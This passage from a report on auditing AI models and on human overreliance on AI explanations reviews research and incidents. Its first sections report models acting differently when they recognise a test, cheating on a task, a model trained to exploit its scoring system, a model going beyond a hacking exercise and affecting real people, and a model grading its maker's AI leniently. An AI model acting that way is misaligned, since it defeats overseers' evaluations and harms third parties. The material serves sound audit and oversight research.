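That conclusion has a narrow basis, because the investigator looked at transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. This approach could explain known suspicious behaviour but was poorly suited to finding a fault that had not caused any.

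Test awareness became more prominent with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the audit transcripts, and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and does not require an effect on a choice.

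cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% could include a model that behaved well only because it recognised a test, or one that treated the scenario as fictional and behaved worse. The first would make the audit too favourable and the second too harsh.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment suggesting that a model may cheat less when it is told it is being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that gave it a tempting opportunity to do so. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, tests only one sentence in one artificial setting.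 But if the effect is general, a low rate of cheating in a recognisable test is weak evidence of a low rate in ordinary use.

Such results leave a lot to judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but complains that the company collects extensive data and then decides informally whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Fixing the threshold in advance, as ISO 14971 recommends for residual risk, would make it easier to see whether the internal evidence could have stopped a release.

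### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind had promoted sparse autoencoders but became more sceptical of them in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Simple linear probes did better and required little compute. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

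One reply is that this task was unfavourable to autoencoders. If a developer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a probe is the obvious choice. The case for autoencoders is stronger when nobody has thought of the problem yet. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, which also compares autoencoders with simpler methods, calls it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions. It distinguishes this from believing that current autoencoders work well, and calls for researchers to show improvements on useful tasks instead of citing reconstruction accuracy.

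A later result makes it harder to defend sparse autoencoders as tools for discovering features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

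Anthropic's use of steering partly answers this criticism. If strengthening a feature reliably changes what the model does, the feature is useful evidence even if it is not one of the model's natural components. But this applies only to features that researchers have found and tested, so it gives no assurance about those the autoencoder missed, which matter most when an assessor reports finding nothing.

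### What does "no sign of the problem" support?

The value of a clean result depends on how often the tool would have found the problem if it existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular hidden fault. The inspection finds the fault in 60% of models that have it, and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that do not. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the fault is:

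(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

The inspection has more than halved the developer's doubt. If it found only 10% of such faults, the chance of a fault after a clean result would still be about 9.5%, and the developer would have learned almost nothing, even though the report could be identical.

A clean inspection result applies only to the fault, model version and situations that the assessors examined. Repeating the inspection with a similar tool adds little evidence if both tools miss the same faults.

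A correct finding about a model's internals doesn't control its behaviour. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards used in general release were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The system card had identified this general kind of behaviour, but preventing it in the exercise would have required another measure, such as cutting off internet access.

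### Testing the assessors with planted faults

Assessors can over-rely on their tools much as a loan officer can over-rely on a model. When a tool misses a fault in a model, they may accept the result because the tool usually seems right. They may also stop looking for other causes because a feature's name sounds convincing. Much of the reviewing is now automated as well. Anthropic used a Claude model as its investigator for Mythos 5.1, and found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that the culprit was Claude, Anthropic's own model.

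Researchers measure such errors by training a fault into a model and asking assessors to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered this hidden objective, while a fourth that could only send prompts did not. The successful teams combined several methods, so the result is stronger evidence for giving assessors broad access than for any one tool.

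*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI investigator tried to identify these behaviours using different sets of tools. Some tools that performed well when tested alone did not make the investigator more successful. Tools for inspecting internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used only prompts and the models' answers.

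A developer can use the same design to measure assessors' overreliance. Suppose 10 of 20 models contain a planted fault. Assessors with the new tool clear 4 of the faulty models, an overreliance rate of 40%, while assessors without it clear 3. The tool has not helped, however informative its readings seem. The test also has to include the 10 sound models, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by calling every model faulty.

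Even if assessors find all 10 faults planted in a model, the test is so small that their true detection rate for faults of that kind could still plausibly be as low as 74%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Minder, Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow subject leaves clearly readable traces in its activations, and many planted faults come from such training. The detection rate for planted faults is therefore probably better treated as an upper estimate of the rate for accidental ones.

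### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps providers show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Providers that sign it agree to assess these risks, including loss of human control over a model, and to decide whether they are acceptable before putting the model on the EU market. They must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

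The Code does not require a provider to explain its model's internals or to use any of the tools described here. It asks for state-of-the-art evaluations and leaves the choice of method largely open. Its examples of methods include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a trait they want to study. Providers must also try to prevent a model from distorting its own evaluation, for example by hiding its capabilities. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate.

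The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. How much they can add depends on what the provider lets them see. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 using an unredacted copy and other materials. It found the evidence generally clear but wanted further analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR's review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was lighter and relied only on the report's text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the text can judge whether the argument is coherent, but they cannot rerun a probe or check whether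 a feature is labelled correctly.

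## Do explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Specialists can spend weeks inspecting a model, but a loan officer or a doctor often has only minutes to judge one output. Most experiments on people in that position have found that explanations make them accept more of the AI's recommendations, both right and wrong. Because most systems are right far more often than wrong, accepting more recommendations can raise the share of correct decisions even if people catch no more mistakes.

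To test whether explanations help, an experiment has to compare people who see an AI system's output with an explanation to people who see only the output. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI predictions generally made people more accurate on two real datasets, but the evidence that explanations added any benefit was inconclusive. Without a group that saw only the predictions, the researchers would have wrongly credited the explanations with the whole improvement.

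The experiment also has to include wrong outputs and report the results for them separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot that gave participants only correct advice. In a study like that, anything that makes people follow the advice more often looks like an improvement.

### Seeing how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the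 model used two inputs or eight, but kept its predictions the same.

The formula overpriced apartments with too many bathrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Anyone who could see the formula could work out that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula corrected the model's inflated price less than people who could not. The model also misjudged a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model gave the best estimates for that apartment, and people who saw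 a formula gave the worst.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, produced the same pattern. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated every price without the model. Seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes.

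The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the suspicion more directly by warning some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the price, even though the formula described the model completely and accurately. People who saw the warning corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

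### Explanations and acceptance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies favouring explanations usually used an AI that was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Explanations look useful in such a study if they persuade people to agree with the AI more often, even though the AI alone would have been more accurate.

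Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Of the 1,626 crowd workers recruited, about 100 per condition passed the screening. The researchers paid bonuses for accuracy and told participants after each review or question whether they had been right.

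One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that LIME or a human expert had chosen as support for the recommendation. For the law questions, an expert wrote a short argument for the AI's answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. With an explanation added, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

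The averages hid the fact that, on beer reviews and law questions, seeing an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to distrust the AI.

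The researchers also tried a more cautious design, in which the AI also explained its second most likely answer when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Replacing LIME's highlights with an expert's on the reviews did not help significantly either. Poor explanation quality was therefore probably not the main obstacle on these tasks.

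### Clinicians and biased advice

Crowd workers who judge beer reviews have little at stake and no special training. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of each patient's respiratory failure.

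The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then assessed six patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the X-rays.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
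| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team meant the fault to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice it. The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

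These heatmaps showed the model's fault correctly, so a more faithful method would probably not have helped the clinicians. A doctor who sees the bones highlighted still has to realise that the model is using the wrong part of the image and that its diagnosis may therefore be wrong. Radiologists might have done this better than the hospital staff in the study, who were also younger than average and answered an online survey.

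The estimate for the biased model is also imprecise. Heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points compared with biased predictions alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions, or made the loss slightly worse. A hospital could not count on them as a safeguard, but the experiment does not prove that they had no effect.

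Other research on medical images is often weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

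Some studies are more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which explanations helped factory workers and radiologists perform better at inspecting images. This may be because a heatmap shows an inspector where to look for a supposed defect, and the inspector can then check whether it is there. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions.

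### Reasons written by language models

Explanations in ordinary sentences are easier to read than heatmaps, and three recent experiments measured how people respond to them.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the researchers did not tell participants this or give them feedback on their performance. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

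Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowd workers eight claims to fact-check, each with a verdict from a mid-sized language model. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for how certain the model was, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The experiment is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

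In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the prices in online listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice based on each car's photographs and technical details, and its advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read the model's written explanations.

The table shows how often people followed the AI before and after the researchers added an explanation. The last column shows the overreliance rate.

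| Experiment and type of explanation | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues: supporting detail, no sources | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% |
| Kim and colleagues: supporting detail, with sources | 73.4% → 79.9% | 68.2% → 76.9% |
| Warren and colleagues: reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Warren and colleagues: reasons for the certainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% |
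| Mishra and colleagues: reasons for the advice | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |

In four of the five rows, people accepted more of both the right and the wrong outputs. The exception is the explanation of uncertainty, which made people slightly more sceptical of both. But Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between their three groups, so neither of their rows is firm evidence of an effect.

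The overreliance rates in different experiments are not comparable. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, which helps explain why participants accepted about four in five wrong answers. Warren and colleagues let people ask for more research without having to do it themselves, so rejecting a verdict took little effort.

### Sources, evidence and contradictions

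In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped participants more than explanations did. When Theta, the AI system, gave answers without explanations, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. When it gave both sources and an explanation, acceptance of wrong answers was 76.9%, almost as high as with neither.

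Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not open them. Part of that gap may exist because people who open sources are more careful anyway.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. So an explanation with a visible sign of an error can help people catch it, but most people still missed or disregarded the sign. This result rests on only three questions. A more capable model may also contradict itself less often when it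 is wrong, leaving readers fewer clues.

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. That share was 83% in the group without explanations, and 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Participants who got explanations seem to have read them in place of some of the evidence. Their overreliance did not rise significantly, perhaps because most still read part of it.

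### Better decisions without better error detection

Mishra and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly how an explanation can improve decisions without helping people find errors. They measured appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct. Explanations raised this share from 61.8% to 63.9% among participants who saw only the AI's overall advice, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among those who also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

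These gains came from people accepting more right advice. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 31% in the odds of overriding wrong advice to a rise of about 20%, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction.

The separate assessments of photographs and details were more clearly harmful. Showing them lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants followed the AI more when its two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate either way.

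If the invented lender's officers responded to explanations as Mishra's participants did, they would accept 423 more of the model's 9,000 right recommendations and 23 more of its 1,000 wrong ones. The lender would make 400 more correct decisions a year and could reasonably call the explanations a success. But it would have no evidence that they worked as a mitigation for wrong recommendations. They could increase the total harm if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than about 18 times as much damage as rejecting a right one.

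### What meta-analyses find

Schemmer and colleagues combined the results of existing experiments in a meta-analysis and found that AI assistance improved performance, but that explanations had no additional effect over predictions alone. The meta-analysis covered 44 studies from nine papers and found explainable AI more effective with text than with tabular data, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field.

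Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can make people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. These effects can cancel out, so explanations may change people's performance even when the average effect is zero. A meta-analysis that combines only overall accuracy will miss this.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger meta-analysis, addresses whether human oversight improves results at all. It combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

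*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work using AI agents that search for new experiments, decide which ones qualify, extract the results and combine them, with little human involvement. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI by 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This estimate overlaps with the earlier one, so the evidence that the problem has grown is weak, but there is no sign in the new estimate that it has gone away.

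These comparisons set a demanding standard, because people with AI can do much better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. For a lender deciding whether to give its loan officers a model, the comparison with people alone may matter more, particularly if the law requires a person to make the decision.

### From experiments to hospitals and banks

Several features of these experiments make it hard to predict from them what overseers do at work. Most participants were crowd workers, who usually earned a few dollars or pounds and never met anyone affected by their decisions. A loan officer has more training, more responsibility and a better understanding of the files, which would probably reduce overreliance. But the officer may also be tired, behind on a quota and used to a model that is nearly always right, which would probably increase it.

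The error rates in these studies were also unusually high. The AI was wrong half the time in Kim's and Warren's studies and a quarter of the time in Mishra's. Researchers need many wrong outputs to measure overreliance, but an overseer at work may see only one in fifty. Someone who has just approved 49 correct recommendations may check the next one less carefully than a participant who has seen several mistakes in 15 minutes.

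The error rate chosen for an experiment also affects the overall result. In Kim's experiment, an explanation without sources raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Half the answers were wrong, so people's overall accuracy rose by 3.2 points. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have risen by 9.4 points, but people would still have been worse at catching mistakes.

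The studies also differed in the feedback they gave. Bansal and colleagues told participants immediately whether they had been right, while Kim and colleagues didn't tell them at all. A radiologist may learn the correct diagnosis days later, and a loan officer may never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Studies that give immediate feedback may therefore overestimate how well people in such jobs catch an AI system's mistakes.

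A study with hundreds of participants can also provide less evidence than it seems to, because they all respond to the same few mistakes. Warren and colleagues used four wrong verdicts, Kim and colleagues twelve wrong answers, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at most two unusual apartments per experiment. More participants would make the estimates for those mistakes more precise but would not show how people respond to other mistakes. A lender that wants to know whether its officers catch applications with a blank income field has to test them on such applications.

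Still, similar results have appeared in tasks involving apartments, reviews, law questions, general knowledge and used cars, whether the explanations were formulas or written reasons. A provider would be unreasonable to assume the opposite about its own system without testing it. Jabbour's study of clinicians also shows that professional training does not reliably fix the problem.

### Are explanations needed if the system is accurate?

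Some of these findings support the view that only outcomes matter. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, a lender could measure its accuracy, follow its recommendations and do without explanations. Mishra's participants made correct decisions at most 66.9% of the time, but would have reached 75% by accepting every recommendation. They overrode correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. Participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues would also have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's price.

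A lender that adopts this view can no longer claim that its officers are a safeguard. If they accept every recommendation, the overreliance rate is 100% by design, and every wrong recommendation leads to a bad decision. The lender then has to show that the model is good enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. Arguing this may be more honest than relying on explanations that do not help officers catch errors, but the AI Act would still require effective human oversight for many high-risk systems.

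Those who disagree accept that outcomes matter but argue that they favour explainability. A model's accuracy is measured on past cases, where it may have been right for reasons that will not hold in future. Jabbour's age-biased model could score well in a hospital where most patients over 80 with respiratory failure do have pneumonia, but it would fail in one where more of them have heart failure. A developer who saw that the heatmaps highlighted bones could find the fault before the model was used there.

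The measured outcomes can also be wrong. Jenna Wiens, one of Jabbour's co-authors, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn that women are at lower risk. A test against the same records would count some of its missed diagnoses as correct and so overstate its accuracy. An explanation that showed the model using the patient's sex would at least give someone a reason to question the records.

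Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, looked at the model's formula, noticed the large value it gave to bathrooms, and used this to find apartments the model would overprice. They point out that this would have been harder with an opaque model. However, seeing the same formula made crowd workers worse at correcting the model's prices.

This makes the argument from outcomes much stronger for developers and auditors, who look for general faults, than for overseers, who have to spot errors in individual cases and often fail to do so in experiments. A provider could therefore have good reason to build an interpretable model but not show overseers its formula.

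A lender's accuracy figures can also miss wrongful refusals, the errors that hurt applicants most, because repayment records cover only approved loans. Explanations that help applicants contest a refusal can reveal some of these errors.

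## Why do people accept wrong outputs that come with explanations?

In most of the experiments described so far, people who saw explanations accepted at least as many wrong outputs as people who did not. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the remedy depends on which is right. If loan officers skip checking the model's outputs because it takes too long, the lender should make checking quicker. If they treat any explanation as a sign that the model is competent, a better-written explanation could lead them to accept more wrong outputs.

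### Checking takes effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain, often without noticing. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Earlier experiments may have found no benefit because their explanations saved little effort. Judging a beer review, for example, is easy without help, and following an expert's argument about a logical reasoning question can take as much effort as answering the question.

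In five studies, 731 crowd workers had to find the one real exit among four in a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The first study varied the size of the maze. Highlighting the path made no clear difference on grids of 10 or 25 squares a side, but it reduced overreliance on grids of 50, which took the most work to solve unaided. The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contain the same information but are harder to follow. People who got the directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighting, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

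The third study made the mistakes more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it, with three wrong suggestions each. In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The fifth study measured how many credits participants would give up to see an explanation. They could earn 100 credits working with the AI's suggestion alone, or fewer if they also saw an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

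This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, because the studies varied effort and reward separately and behaviour mostly shifted as predicted. But the mazes were a favourable case, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw that anybody could recognise. The SHAP values in the earlier example of a mistyped income contained no such flaw.

The argument can be written as a condition for when checking is worthwhile:

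chance the output is wrong × chance the check reveals it × gain from catching it > effort of checking

The gain here is what the overseer personally gets from checking. In the fourth study, the bonus went to the person doing the work. A loan officer who stops a wrongful refusal spares the applicant harm but may get no credit for it, because the lender rarely learns which refused applicants would have repaid. High stakes for applicants therefore do not guarantee that officers will check carefully.

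### Some explanations offer nothing to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the answer. In one example, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In another, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but the highlighted praise makes the wrong answer look reasonable.

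The lender's screen could resemble either example. Suppose it shows "monthly income €1,800" with a link to the payslip. An officer who opens the link and sees €2,800 has found the error. If the screen shows "income 0.4, debt 0.2" instead, she has nothing to compare those numbers with.

Links to sources help only people who open them, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source. The two arguments are therefore compatible. To be useful, an explanation has to make checking possible, and checking has to be worth the effort.

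Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three, people given explanations also outperformed both, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

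The pattern is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and one of the five successes is the maze research. An explanation could also reduce overreliance without helping people do better than both the AI alone and their own unaided performance.

Checking an explanation does not always show whether the output is right. A right answer can come with a flawed explanation, so an overseer who rejects every output with a bad explanation will sometimes reject a correct one. Some answers also cannot be verified when the decision is made. A loan officer can check the income figure and whether the lender's rules allow the loan, but not whether the applicant will repay. Two applicants with identical files may receive the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other defaults.

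For cases where people cannot check an output, Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by strategy instead of outcome. Accepting an output is then appropriate whenever the AI is likely to do better than the person. By that standard, some of what experimenters count as overreliance is a sensible decision that turned out badly. An officer who cannot check a recommendation but knows that the model is usually right has a good reason to accept it.

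### An explanation can pass for competence

A third view is that people use a mental shortcut, taking the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more willing to let someone use a photocopier when the request included an empty reason, "because I have to make copies". According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer proposed that people notice when no reason is given, but consider the content of a reason carefully only if something prompts them to.

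This view predicts that even an empty explanation will increase acceptance, whereas an empty explanation should make no difference if people respond only to how easily they can check an answer.

Several studies of trust support the prediction. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite one in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system almost as much as real ones did. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated the answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were taken at random from other people's questions. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, so they took some notice of the content, but they checked the links for only about 10% of the answers that had any.

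*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that adding an explanation made people rate a system as more reliable and competent, whether the explanation used pictures, rules or sentences. Their ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was did not consistently rise, so they seem to have gained confidence in it without feeling that they understood it better.

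Other results count against the idea that people use the presence of an explanation as a shortcut for judging competence. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant embedded in a discussion page, and half of the users also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis". The panel did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent or affect any of three kinds of trust. In the maze studies, written directions that were hard to follow did not increase overreliance, although they should have if any explanation signals competence. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features that affect trust, such as a name for the AI, which may have weakened the shortcut.

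Most of the supporting evidence consists of trust ratings, and people can rate a system highly and still reject its mistakes. The shortcut probably contributes to overreliance in some settings, but these studies do not show that it is the main cause. An explanation can also persuade through its content, so even a careful reader may accept a wrong answer that is supported by good arguments.

### Understanding less than one thinks

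Explanations can also make people overconfident in their own understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) links it to both overreliance on AI outputs and unjustified rejection of them.

The explanations that seem clearest may be the riskiest. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people found explanations easiest to understand when they grasped what was stated but misjudged what was left out. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which people generalize from an explanation of one case to the whole model.

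An officer who reads "income 0.4, debt 0.2" for one applicant may conclude that income always counts twice as much as debt. But in the invented model, if the next applicant has a good income and high debts, income contributes nothing to her score and debt contributes 0.1. If the software then wrongly reports a low income for her, the officer may accept the refusal because it fits this mistaken rule.

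The illusion can weaken when people have to apply their understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports research in which people rated their understanding lower after doing so. These findings concern what people believe about a model. Such beliefs plausibly lead people to accept wrong outputs, but the evidence for that is less direct than the maze studies' evidence for the role of effort.

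### Time, volume, rare errors and blame

An explanation that helps in an experiment may fail at work because people don't have time to use it. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Similarly, a loan officer with 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and so can't do a three-minute check of every file.

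When a model is more accurate, people have less reason to check each output, although the mistakes that remain may be just as harmful. If a three-minute check catches every mistake and one recommendation in ten is wrong, the officer spends 30 minutes checking for each mistake she finds. If one in fifty is wrong, she spends two and a half hours.

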